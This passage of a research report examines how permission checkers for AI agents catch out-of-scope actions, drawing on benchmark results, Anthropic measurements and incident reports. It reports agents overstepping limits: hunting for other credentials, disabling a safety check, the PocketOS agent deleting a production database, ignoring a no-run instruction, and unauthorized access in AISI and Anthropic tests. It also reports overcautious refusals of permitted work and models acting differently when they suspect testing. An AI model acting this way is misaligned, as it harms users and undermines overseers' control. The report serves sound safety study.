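The instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. Similarly, an agent sent to fetch an invoice may not switch the account to electronic delivery, because that was the agent's idea.

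Users can edit the part of the instructions that lists which domains, storage buckets, code-hosting organizations and internal services count as inside their environment. By default, only the code repository where the agent is working does. The intent-based check therefore includes a short literal list. Unlike an allowlist entry, a trusted domain doesn't guarantee approval, because the checker may still block a destructive command there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a firmer limit that the company added later, under which the checker should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, even if the user asks for them.

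### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions. The first set was 10,000 real calls from its employees' work. The second was 52 "overeager" actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic leaks, which included sending private data to outside servers and hiding passwords in web addresses.

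| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage can therefore only allow actions that the first stage flagged, which can remove false blocks but also add misses.

The reduction in false blocks matters because tasks involve many calls. If a task takes 40 legitimate calls, each with the same independent chance of a false block, the chance of at least one false block is about 97% with the first stage alone (1 − 0.915⁴⁰) and about 15% with both stages (1 − 0.996⁴⁰).

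False blocks probably cluster in unusual tasks, which would leave more sessions without any than if they were spread evenly. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a block, whether correct or not. A false block usually leads to one retry, because Claude Code instructs the agent to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

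The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, it took "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. A checker could make the same mistake with the invoice request if it noticed that the agent was changing a billing setting but decided that "fetch the latest invoice" covered the change.

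### Compared with people

A miss rate of 17% could still be an improvement if people miss more. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved.

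The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed 110. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people stop reading repeated prompts, but weaker evidence about scope, because a checker can recognize a clearly dangerous command without knowing much about the task. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and the study doesn't report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in the same sessions.

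People seem to read plans more carefully than permission prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but 3% of permission prompts. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but the gap is still a reason to design agents that ask about the scope once, before the work starts.

### When the request leaves the target open

An independent test of auto mode produced much worse figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine work on company software, such as cleaning up old files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves the exact targets, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. The agent made 253 changes, which the researchers compared with a reference answer.

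Claude Code let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope changes, partly because its checker skips file edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 changes. When the agent lacked the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file that recorded the item instead. Among the 160 changes the checker judged, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

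Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic used actions from real work. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't discuss the benchmark. The fullest response so far is a November study that reused the same requests to find out why checkers fail on them.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each product ran the 128 AmPermBench tasks and 244 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted attacks. The researchers recorded every action that reached a checker and the checker's decision. They labelled an action authorized if the benchmark's reference answer permitted changing all of the action's targets.

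On the AmPermBench tasks, the checkers made these errors:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorized actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the authorized actions than of the out-of-scope ones. The researchers could not show statistically that the checker in any of the three products distinguished between the two kinds of action.

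This happens mostly because the requests leave out the rules that the actions break. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. The reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

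No checker could have worked out those rules from its input, so the high miss rates don't show that the models reason badly. Anthropic's rule about the agent's own choices seems to require blocking whenever the target is uncertain, and the miss rates show that the checkers didn't do this. But such strict blocking would also have stopped authorized actions, because the agent had to infer the targets of many of those too.

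When requests named their target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. For the vaguest group of requests, Claude Code and Qwen Code each did so for 31%, and Codex for 75%. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they varied the wording of 69 tasks for agents running on smaller models. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% stayed in scope when the request named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when it described the target most vaguely. Making the intended action vague reduced this share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

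### Why a stronger model didn't help

Yang and colleagues then sent the recorded actions to a stronger checker model from each product's maker. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Only Claude Code seemed to improve, with misses falling from 10 to 1 out of 24.

The improvement came entirely from refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker returns no verdict. This stopped out-of-scope actions, but it also raised false blocks on 224 authorized actions from AgentDojo from 23 to 134. Under this rule, a checker that was switched off would also have had few misses, so a miss rate means little without the false-block rate.

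More reasoning by the agent doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.3% of runs with low reasoning effort and 19.1% with high.

Extra information about the targets also had little effect on misses. Yang and colleagues tested one checking procedure with nine models, one of them in two versions. With the usual input, the models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions. They missed 62% when the input also included the results of earlier tool calls, and 59% when it included those results plus each target's owner and status. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if nobody has said that colleagues' files are off limits.

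### Adding one sentence about the limit

The researchers next added a scope statement to each request. For the file clean-up, the statement permits deleting only files in the development environment that belong to the user, Alex, and are part of the login component. The other statements also set conditions on environment, owner and component, except that those for code branches name protected branches instead of a component. Because the clean-up statement sets conditions instead of listing individual files, it would still apply if someone added new files.

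Each product's checker judged the same recorded actions again, with and without the statement.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Misses, with scope statement | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False blocks, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| False blocks, with scope statement | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The original requests have slightly different scores here because the checkers' answers can vary between runs. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 in three rounds. The range for Codex covers two runs. In the paper's abstract, the fall in misses applies to the 132 actions with unstated rules, but the paper's table counts all 143.

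Both kinds of error rarely fall together. A checker that only became stricter would miss fewer forbidden actions but block more allowed ones, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it refused to answer. These checkers improved on both because they had become able to tell allowed actions from forbidden ones.

However, the researchers derived the statements from the benchmark's reference answers. Together with the original requests, the statements reproduce every label in the data the researchers examined. The experiment therefore measures how well a checker applies a complete and correct rule. The study didn't test partial or incorrect statements, but a real user might forget the condition on ownership or get the environment wrong.

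Once the rule was explicit, information about the target became useful. In the common procedure, stating the rule reduced misses from 58% to 9%. Adding tool results reduced them to 2%, and adding current facts about each target reduced them to 1%. Tool results helped most with cancelling jobs, where the command contains only a number. They reduced missed out-of-scope cancellations from 60% to 4%, because without them the models couldn't see whose job it was.

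Yang and colleagues' results complicate Anthropic's decision to remove tool results from its checker's input. In Anthropic's tests, the checker was worse at catching overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. But those tests used requests as people had written them, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this material may have a different effect when the limit is explicit. Anthropic has since restored some facts, and the checker now sees whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there.

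Another kind of error remained in Codex, whose checker rates both how well the request authorizes an action and how risky the action is. With scope statements, it gave a low authorization rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions in the second run. It blocked all 46 of those it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In nearly all of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small. The checker had identified the limit but weighed it against other considerations. On the supplier's site, a checker like this could rate the switch to electronic delivery as unrequested and still allow it because the user can switch back.

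#### When the agent sees the limit too

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each ran all 128 AmPermBench tasks again with the scope statements included in the requests. No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in these 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with an out-of-scope change.

The share of tasks that ended in the right state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often tried to write to memory files that it wasn't allowed to change, which left tasks unfinished for reasons unrelated to the statement.

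These runs can't be used to estimate the checkers' miss rates, because they contained no out-of-scope actions. They suggest that a stated condition may help mainly when the agent plans its route, before the checker is involved. This fits Kaplow's argument that people find it easier to follow a limit they can look up in advance. The evidence is narrow, because the tasks came from four kinds of operation and used only eight different statements. None of the out-of-scope actions in the study came from an attack.

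### Can people write the conditions?

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) also supports explicit limits, in a different setting. Beno tested small, fast models that answer a set of questions about an action with probabilities instead of text. The questions came from rules such as "permanently deletes data". When each rule had only a one-sentence definition, the models often misjudged which actions it covered. Beno then added examples and counterexamples to clarify, for instance, whether moving a file to the trash counts as permanent deletion.

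The share of hazards caught rose for all 23 models in the main comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. Jev 1.14 went from catching 89.3% of hazards to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The improvement didn't depend on listing particular commands. When Beno replaced the names of commands, services and folders with general descriptions, the ten strongest models caught almost exactly as many hazards.

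Beno works for a company that sells this kind of checker. All the test actions were synthetic. As in Yang and colleagues' study, the labels followed the fuller version of the rules, so some "misses" under the short definitions may have been reasonable readings of an incomplete rule. The rules also cover general kinds of action rather than what a particular task requires.

Companies already write conditions like these. Vorwerck describes how an engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve any action that communicates with another person. This condition covers email, Slack and any messaging service the company adopts later, so the manager doesn't need to list them.

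Ordinary users may find it harder to commit themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group was asked to approve each action individually. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

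| | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|
| User approves each action | 60% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 54% |
| User writes four rules | 40% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the system was already under control, but the study can't establish why they approved these actions. Yan recruited some of the third group separately, and the difference between that group and the group with model review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

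Yan's rules are less specific than Yang and colleagues' scope statements. "Ask before spending money" doesn't identify which purchases the task needs, whereas "delete only my own files" separates permitted targets from forbidden ones. Yan's result is therefore more a reason to worry about who will write the conditions, and how, than evidence that conditions fail. A tool could draft a specific condition for the user to confirm, but neither study tested that.

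### Telling the agent who may do what

Whether an agent may act sometimes depends on facts that aren't in the request. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 135 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, the user makes the same request about the same document, but one fact differs, which makes the action authorized in one scenario and unauthorized in the other. For example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, which include sending a client's contact list to a colleague. A verified colleague wrote the memo in one scenario, and an outsider wrote it in the other.

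A model passes a pair only if it acts in the authorized half and refuses in the unauthorized one, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The researchers tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with different amounts of authorization context. This context could include a source label, which shows who wrote a document and whether the system verified the author, and a capability list, which lists what the current session may do.

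| What the model receives | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| Source labels | 54% | 63% | 20% |
| Capability list | 83% | 61% | 46% |
| Both | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| Both, plus perfect blocking | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Without context, the two halves of a pair look identical to the model, so it can pass only by giving different answers to the same input. The 5.8% measures that random variation, not the models' judgment. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a similar benchmark for company agents, reports that a checker that always gives the same answer to the same text could get both versions right in at most 1.41% of the benchmark's tasks. To do better, the checker has to look up facts in the company's systems.

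In the last row, a program blocks every unauthorized call, so any remaining failure is an authorized action that the agent didn't complete. No checker can fix these failures, because a checker can only stop actions. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures. In 22%, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive, such as personnel data, although the user had permission to use it. In 12%, the model claimed that an authorization was missing, although the system hadn't reported one missing.

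This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that explicit limits also reduce false blocks. But SudoBench tests the agent's own decision to act, and some of its failures have other causes, such as a five-turn limit that caused 15% of the failures on authorized requests with both kinds of context. The main SudoBench tests date from April and May 2026, so newer models may complete more of the authorized requests.

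The results differed greatly between models. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones, even with full context. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused nearly all the unauthorized requests but completed only 33–61% of the authorized ones. Anyone choosing a model for an agent would therefore need to know both rates.

### From commands and documents to web destinations

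None of these experiments includes a redirect to a login service or a file loaded from a CDN. AmPermBench covers jobs, services, files and code branches, and Yang and colleagues switched off Codex's network access. SudoBench includes sending email and posting data, but its agent doesn't browse the web.

The closest evidence about destinations is Anthropic's test of synthetic leaks, where the checker missed 5.7% of attempts to send data outside. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, agents faced 72 scenarios with planted instructions, some of them through a browser, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without auto mode or any other added safeguard, so it is hard to tell from this test how much the checker contributed.

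The error rates from commands therefore don't transfer to the web, but the problem of missing rules does. A checker can't enforce "only my own account" on a supplier's site if nobody has said it, any more than it can protect a colleague's files. For the invoice, a stated condition might be:

"Use only my own account with the supplier. You may continue an existing login, but don't enter a password or grant any access. Download the invoice and don't change any settings."

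This excludes all four overreaches from the original example without naming any hosts: the identity provider's settings page, another customer's file, the found password and the billing change. It also permits the login redirect and the storage host, provided the checker can identify them as part of the supplier's process.

That is harder on the web than in a company's own systems. A database can record who owns a file, but the name `login.idp.example` doesn't show whether the supplier uses that service. Text on a page may say that it does, but an attacker may have written that text. The browser has better evidence because it has a record of which server issued each redirect. It could pass this record to the checker without any text from the page, much as SudoBench's source labels come from the system and not from the document. The checker would still have to interpret the record carefully,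 since an attacker can use an open redirect on the supplier's site to send the browser anywhere.

Clicks are also harder to judge than commands, because a command usually names the operation and its target. To judge a click, a checker would need the request that the click produces, as in ceLLMate, or a reliable description of the button.

Paired scenarios like SudoBench's could test this directly. In both scenarios, the agent would arrive at the same login host with the same request from the user. In one, the supplier's server would send it there to continue a login, and in the other, a planted link would send it there to approve a stranger's access. A list of hosts would produce the same result in both cases, as would a checker given only the address.

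## Incidents and tests in which agents left their scope

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did something the user hadn't intended. It adapted five entries to show what Claude Code's checker should block. It gives no dates or counts for them, so they are closer to illustrations than to full incident reports. In each case, the request left something unspecified, and the agent decided it without asking.

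### What the requests left open

In two cases, users didn't specify which items they meant. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server whose names matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although that job could have been a colleague's.

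In two other cases, the target was clear but the permitted methods were not. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and started searching the machine for other credentials. Another tried to deploy new software, failed a safety check, and tried again with the check turned off.

In the last case, the user hadn't said who could see the work. An agent prepared to share a script for debugging by posting it on GitHub Gist, a service for publishing code snippets.

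The table shows whether each kind of limit would probably have stopped these actions, judging from Anthropic's short descriptions.

| Action | Site list | OAuth scope | Stated condition that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete shared branches | no, the work needs that server | only if the token can't delete branches | "Delete only branches on my own machine" |
| Cancel the closest match | no, the right job is on the same cluster | only if the token covers just the user's jobs, and not if the user has several | "Cancel only a job I own, and ask if several fit" |
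| Search for other credentials | no, the search happens on the user's machine | limits what a found token can do, but not the search | "If the login fails, stop and ask me" |
| Turn off the safety check | no | only if skipping the check needs its own permission | "Don't skip any checks" |
| Post the script | yes, unless the list allows GitHub for other work | yes, if the token can't create Gists | "Don't publish my files" |

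A site list would stop at most one of the five cases, and the five-host list stopped none of the overreaches in the invoice task. The conditions in the last column would stop more, but it is easy to write a condition for a failure that has already happened. The user with the old branches would have had to think of the shared server beforehand.

Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. Better information can prevent a mistake. If the agent had looked up who owned the job, it could have left a colleague's job alone. But the agent that searched for credentials already knew that its login had failed and that nobody had given it another one, so it needed a rule about what to do next.

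### When a login fails

A site list that omits `login.idp.example` leaves the invoice agent in much the same position, unable to sign in and finish its task. The agent can stop, ask the user, or look for another way in. The false block can therefore lead to a miss, so a list that is too strict could make overreach more likely unless another limit blocks the other ways in.

"Do whatever the task needs" doesn't rule out using another login, because the task does need a login. Anthropic's checker has two more specific rules, stated by default so the user doesn't have to write them. One allows standard ways of signing in, and the other forbids searching credential stores for tokens that work. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. If the blocks continue and no user is present, Claude Code ends the run. The agent would then not fetch the invoice,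 which is the right outcome if nobody has authorized another login.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database after an AI agent met a similar obstacle. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test copy of the system when it found that its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live data and its backups.

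PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported.

A list of allowed sites would probably have permitted the deletion, because PocketOS's systems ran on Railway, but a token with narrower permissions would have stopped it. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes, and Crane says nothing in Railway's process for creating tokens warned of this. Crane also says every Railway token had the same permissions, but Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, lists four levels of access, the broadest covering everything in an account. PocketOS may therefore have had a safer option without knowing it.

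PocketOS also had written rules. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, although the agent described the deletion as a violation. A rule such as "Delete nothing unless I ask" would have covered it, but no program enforced the rules. Crane concludes that the services that agents call should enforce the limits.

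The agent also wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged only to the test system. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterward even when that explanation is wrong. The deletion request is much better evidence of what it did.

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Abdelwahab says the same now applies to deletions requested by programs. This remedy doesn't depend on interpreting anyone's intent. A supplier could also let customers undo a change to their delivery setting, though that wouldn't recover an invoice already sent to a stranger.

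### Clear limits, missing limits and false information

Some agents have ignored clear limits. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug in the mode that should have restricted the agent. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's report on that model, describes a case in which someone asked the model to end one particular evaluation and it ended every evaluation on the system, despite warnings to be careful. Better wording would probably not have helped in either case, but a permission that covered only the one evaluation would have protected the others.

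In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access for a cybersecurity exercise without telling them what was off limits. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Some were directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

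In several of the runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the intended scope. As with a failed login, the agent looked for another route when the permitted one appeared closed. But agents also left their scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so apparent obstacles explain only part of the behaviour.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it now plans tighter network controls for these exercises. Choosing which sites to permit will take some care, because much of the unwanted activity took place on GitHub, which is also a common source of tools.

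Giving an agent false information about its environment can be worse than leaving out a limit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A checker that read the same instructions might have approved Claude's actions. There is a strong case for a literal limit here because the task required no outside hosts. A program that blocked every outside address would have protected those organizations regardless of what Claude or a checker believed.

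### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports show that a failure can happen, and good ones include the steps that led to it. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody writes a report when an agent stops at a login page and asks for help. They also can't show whether literal or intent-based limits are safer, because each incident happened under one set of limits and nobody repeated the task under another.

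Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access to check whether its four cases were isolated, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such breaches are rare in Anthropic's records, but it doesn't show how often agents exceed their scope. The search flagged fewer than 2% of the transcripts for review, and a batch deletion of someone's branches would not have been serious enough to count.

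In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a document about its Mythos 5.1 model that overreach aimed at finishing the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is normally one response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds. If each completion carried an independent 0.01% risk, about 2% of 200-completion tasks would include an overreach. The reported rate also excludes any overreach the monitoring missed.

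### What agents do when a program stops them

A blocked agent may also give up on work it could have finished by permitted means. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work on the command line. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

- **Open:** the agent had administrator rights and unrestricted internet access.
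- **Ordinary user:** the agent lost its administrator rights.
- **Strict:** the agent could also reach only 205 listed domains, plus its own model's servers, and change files in only a few folders.

Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they discovered them through error messages. Under the strict policy, every model's task completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest drop in completion rate and the largest increase in cost.

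Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strict policy. On the other 82, the runs ended as follows:

| Policy | Success | Out of time | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Early stops barely increased, so the agents rarely gave up at the first obstacle. However, the researchers counted a failed run as an early stop only if it was among the shortest tenth for its task, so an agent that tried for a while and then gave up would appear under "wrong solution".

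Most of the lost success came from removing administrator rights. The site list and the other strict limits together lowered success by only another 1.8 points on these tasks. The list contained only nine of the 30 domains used in the benchmark's own solutions, but agents could usually get the same software from a permitted site. The list alone made one task impossible. A missing site would matter more in the invoice task, because no other site can sign the user in to the supplier or provide the PDF.

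Agents often kept trying after an action was blocked. Runs that hit the site list averaged 10.5 blocked network requests, compared with 1.4 blocked actions in runs that hit the limits on administrator rights. In a closer study of two tasks, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a tool it couldn't download. A program enforced the limits, so these workarounds stayed within them. The same persistence could take an agent past a limit that is only a written rule, but the benchmark didn't test this.

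In one task, the models came close to obeying the letter of a limit while defeating the purpose of the work. Every model installed a statistics program and used it to calculate the right answers, but none made the program available in a new session. All 36 runs under the strict policy failed, compared with 11% under the open policy.

The grading could also be too literal. In another task, the test accepted a tool only at one exact location, where the strict policy prohibited changes. When Davidovich and colleagues also accepted a working copy in a permitted folder, the success rate rose from 0% to 81%.

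### Behaviour in tests and in ordinary work

*Permission Denied* measures the drawbacks of limits but doesn't measure how often models break out of a test environment. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports less of that behaviour from Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

The improvement may not carry over fully to ordinary work, because Mythos 5.2 often suspected that it was being tested. In automated behavioural audits, Anthropic found signs inside the model that this suspicion had influenced a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If the suspicion made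 the model more careful, the model would cross such boundaries more often in work that doesn't look like a test.
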